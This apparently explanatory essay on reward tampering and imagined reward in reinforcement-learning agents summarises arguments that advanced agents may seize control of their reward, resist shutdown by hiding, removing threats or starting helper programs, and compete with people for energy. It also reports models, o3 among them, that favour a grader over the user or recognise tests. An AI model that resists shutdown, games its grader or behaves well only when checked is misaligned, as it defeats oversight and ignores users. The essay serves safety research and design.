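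Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone will replace the program. The agent can then expect about 100 more steps of full reward. If locking a door would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, it could expect about 1,000. It therefore has a strong reason to lock the door, even though it is already getting the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that seeks only to survive will sometimes become timid. If it comes to believe that an action would delete its program, even briefly, it will never try that action again, and so will never find out whether the belief was wrong. An agent that could use the box to fake achieving its goal might first look for a safe place to do so. They suggest that it could find safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

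The result also depends on the agent seeing the world accurately while it fakes its reward. An AI that gave itself credit for success but kept observing its surroundings could defend itself well, unlike one so absorbed in imagined scenes that it stopped observing them.

### Would it guard its reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make the more alarming argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its own reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. An agent watches the box through a camera and tries to maximise the number. From its experience so far, it can't tell whether its reward is the number on the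 box or the number the camera records. It can find out by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so from then on it tries to control what the camera records.

Controlling the camera for a day would not be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Asteroids and cosmic rays could damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to make this slightly less likely. People would then have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy. Switching it off late might not help. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen suggests that the agent could start a helper program to protect its reward, and that the helper would keep running after people had unplugged the original.

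Cohen's essay also goes through the six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its world works, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its reward is the signal itself, such as the number the camera sees.
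4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

Some agents don't fit these assumptions. A chess program would probably never hypothesize that its reward was a signal in a computer, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler explanation than one involving planet Earth and a machine that simulates chess. Cohen has also designed a system that shuts the AI and its human operator in a box together and ends the session if anything threatens the box.

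An agent that cares only about the near future has little reason to guard its reward. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host suggests that the agent might just seal itself in a room, and Cohen asks, "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen imagines an agent that could raise its chance of keeping full reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If it gets a reward of 1 per day and would otherwise lose everything, the improvement is worth

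0.0000009 × 365,000,000 ≈ 330 days of reward

The agent would therefore give up most of a year's reward to build a comet defence. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, its whole future is worth only 100 days of reward, so it would give up only about eight seconds of reward for the same improvement. Making an agent this short-sighted would remove most of the danger, but also make it useless for long projects.

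The main objection comes from Alex Turner, who argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training need not produce an agent that pursues reward at all. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what earns points, and then do that. It is therefore using its score as evidence about what to aim for, and it could interfere with that evidence. According to an answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, smart agents trained by reinforcement can likewise be expected to pursue reward, though not every system can.

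Cohen's example shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue a score, but not that it would sacrifice everything else to do so. A student can learn a new game in an afternoon, try to score points while she plays, and still go home for dinner. Cohen explains this by saying that people have innate desires that did not come from reinforcement learning, probably including a preference for the real world over daydreams. If he is right, this helps explain why people do not substitute fantasy for action, but it gives no reason to expect the same of an AI without such desires.

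An agent that rewards itself by imagining has no camera to guard, but it still needs electricity and a working computer, so the same reasoning applies if it plans far ahead to maximise its reward. Metoyer's small agents, which failed to learn their task once they could satisfy their own needs, were useless but harmless. An AI that rewards itself would become dangerous only if it could also make long plans and carry them out.

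### Four ways to make results matter

Designers can give an agent imagined rewards and still make it depend on real results. The table compares four ways of doing this, which designers can combine.

| Design | Benefit | Cost | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use imagination only for planning | Picturing success earns nothing | Slow learning when real rewards are rare | A faulty world model makes bad plans look good |
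| Let only outside results set the training reward | Generous self-grades earn nothing | Somebody has to measure results | The agent learns to please the grader |
| Pay less each time for unconfirmed success | Encouragement without endless reward | Slow, ambitious ideas lose support | Trivial confirmations restore the reward |
| Schedule checks against real outcomes | Drift comes to light | Real tests take time and money | The agent behaves well only during checks |

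**Planning.** A programming agent could imagine three ways to fix a bug, try the most promising one, and get reward only if the software then worked. Better world models would reduce its mistakes, but it might still interfere with the outside reward. Everitt and colleagues propose that an agent judge plans by its current reward function, to try to stop it from changing that function. Cohen objects that the agent would still want to control the observations that go into the function. He argues that Everitt and colleagues' remedy for that works only if the agent starts with an accurate model of its world, which nobody can write for the real world.

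**Outside results.** Ignoring a model's own grades reduces grade inflation but, as Africa and Ting found, doesn't always end it. The model can also aim for whatever an outside grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user. They picked this example by hand, but in tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. More training with the same grader may not help, because a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences already gets full reward, which leaves nothing for training to correct.

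**Fading reward.** Paying less for repeated imagining would imitate the limited appetite that Ainslie describes in people. Suppose a research AI gets a reward of 4 for thinking of a promising experiment, and half as much each time it returns to the idea without running the experiment. However long it dwells on the idea, it can get at most

4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 8

A real result would restore the full reward. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new idea or a real result. If the AI could get another reward of 4 by rewording the experiment, or restore its full reward with a trivial test, the limit would achieve little. A simpler option is to shrink the bonus for everything as training goes on. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such method, PIES, which restores the original best policy by the end of training.

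Limiting the total reward isn't enough. In one of Metoyer's training settings, agents learned the task in 11 of 20 runs when they had only the task's own reward. When they also had a satisfaction signal they could fill themselves, they learned it in 1 of 20, even though the reward from that signal was limited. Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified version of the task, the reset action was worth only 0.012 to a perfect planner. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, agents still learned the real task in only 3 of 20 runs. A penalty of 0.1 did work, but it was far larger than the reset's calculated value. A designer who sets the penalty by calculating what a perfect agent would do may therefore set it much too low.

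**Checks.** How often to check depends on how much the agent can gain from false claims. Suppose it gains 0.2 each time it claims a success it hasn't had, and loses 5 each time a check exposes it. False claims stop paying once the designer checks more than

0.2 / 5 = 4 per cent of tasks

The checks should come at random, since an agent that knows when to expect them can behave well only at those times. They also have to look like ordinary work. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between user and grader as a test, and submitted the code that the user preferred.

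### A bonus that the agent repays

Sometimes a designer wants to reward signs of progress, because real success comes too rarely for the agent to learn from. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which plan is best. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, adds a bonus at every step:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

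Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is a number that indicates how promising a state looks. The state can include what the agent is imagining. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 while the agent imagines success and 0 otherwise. The bonuses are then

- 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for starting to imagine success
- 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for each further step of imagining it
- 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 for stopping

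If the agent goes on imagining for ever, its discounted total is

9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0

If it stops at the next step, the total is 9 − 0.9 × 10, which is also zero. If it imagines for two further steps and then stops, the total is

9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 × 10 = 0

The bonus works like a loan. The agent gets 9 at the start and repays it with interest, either gradually or all at once.

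The same thing happens with any potential. Write Φ₀ for the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ for the next state, and so on. The discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

Every potential after Φ₀ is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so only −Φ₀ remains, and it is the same for every plan that begins in the same state. If one such plan was worth 3 more than another before the bonus, it is still worth 3 more afterwards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but that no agent can raise its total by looping.

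Take the earlier agent whose endless series of projects was worth 23.6. If it imagines success for one step before starting work, the bonuses cancel out and it has only delayed the projects. Its best plan is to start work at once, unless imagining helps it do the work better. Now suppose the designer pays 9 whenever the agent starts imagining and charges nothing afterwards. By starting and stopping at alternate steps, the agent gets

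9 + 0.81 × 9 + 0.81² × 9 + … ≈ 47.4

This is twice what the projects are worth, so the agent would never work again. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that weren't potential-based. They also proved that any such bonus can change the best plan unless the designer knows more about the environment.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave agents learning to find their way through a small maze a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away. The agents could therefore gain reward by going back and forth. In all 20 runs, they failed to learn the task.

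Potential-based shaping treats imagined success as an estimate of value. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given the shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The imagined success encourages the agent to try something, and experience then corrects the estimate. The potential may even be wrong or change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). But it needs an upper limit. If an agent could double Φ at every step by imagining success more vividly, it could keep gaining more reward than the shaping later subtracted.

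### What shaping does not guarantee

If a task ends while the agent is imagining success, the agent never repays the bonus, so it could start imagining on the last step and keep the 9. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must therefore be zero in every final state, which makes the agent repay everything as the task ends. Some designers relax this rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that with zero potential at the end, every attempt that misses the goal can earn the same total, however close it came. Leaving some potential at the end may speed up learning, but it could also change which plan is best.

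The rule about final states can also mislead a learner. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave each square in a maze a potential between −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Some squares contained lava, which ended the attempt, so the rule set their potential to 0 too, and stepping into lava raised the potential just as reaching the goal did. Halfway through the maze, with potentials based on straight-line distance, a step into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying was never the best plan, because it meant losing the reward at the goal, but the bonus still more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

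The guarantee concerns the best plan, which real learners may not find. In the same experiments, potentials based on the shortest route around obstacles sped up learning in the lava maze, but those based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit over no bonus. In a different maze, some agents that could see only a small area got stuck in loops and never learned, even with the shortest-route potentials. Metoyer's satisfaction reward has nearly the potential-based form, but most agents with the reset action failed to learn.

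Shaping can't fix a bad outside reward either. If an AI's reward is the grade it gives itself, its best plan is to grade generously, and a potential-based bonus doesn't change that. For the same reason, such a bonus won't work when a designer wants imagined reward to change what an agent does. Alex, who could gain 8.5 by lying and 4 by owning up, stayed honest because he imagined Hugh's disapproval. If that imagined disapproval were a potential-based bonus, it would cancel out, and lying would still gain him 4.5 more than owning up. A designer who wants an agent to have something like human pride therefore has to accept that imagined approval will change its best plan, and use checks to find out whether the change is for the better.

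### How a designer could test for substitution

A designer can test for fantasy substitution by training two sets of agents that differ only in whether imagined success earns reward. Several runs of each are necessary because results vary by chance. For every agent, the designer records three things throughout training:

1. **Internal reward**, with the part that comes from imagined or claimed success listed separately.
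2. **Audited results**, meaning success on tasks that people or programs check without the agent's influence. These scores must not feed back into training.
3. **Time spent acting**, such as the share of steps in which a programming agent runs a test or changes a file instead of predicting what would happen.

The designer then compares the agents that get imagined reward with those that don't.

| Internal reward | Audited results | Time spent acting | Likely explanation |
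|---|---|---|---|
| Same or higher | Worse | Less | Fantasy substitution |
| Same or higher | Worse | Same | Exploiting a grader or a world model |
| Same or higher | Better | Less | Useful planning |
| Lower | Worse | Less | Failure to learn, or discouragement |

Suppose agents without imagined reward succeed on 60 per cent of audited tasks and spend 70 per cent of their steps acting. If agents with imagined reward report more reward but succeed on 45 per cent and spend only 40 per cent of their steps acting, the designer should suspect that they are substituting imagination for action. If they succeed on 75 per cent despite acting less, the extra imagining is probably helping. The designer should therefore treat time spent acting as only a clue and use the audited results to judge whether there is a problem.

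Metoyer's experiment is a useful model. It recorded task success separately from the training reward and compared agents with and without the reset action on the same random seeds. Metoyer also wrote down predictions before each main round of training and reported that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. The harm showed up in the comparison of task success. Someone who looked only for a growing habit of self-reward would have missed it, because the agents never came to prefer the reset.

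To confirm the cause, the designer can copy agents that show signs of substitution and continue training them with one change to each copy. Some copies stop getting reward for imagined success, while others keep that reward but get a corrected world model. If audited results recover only in the copies without imagined reward, that reward was probably the problem. If they recover in the copies with the corrected world model, the agents were probably acting on bad forecasts.
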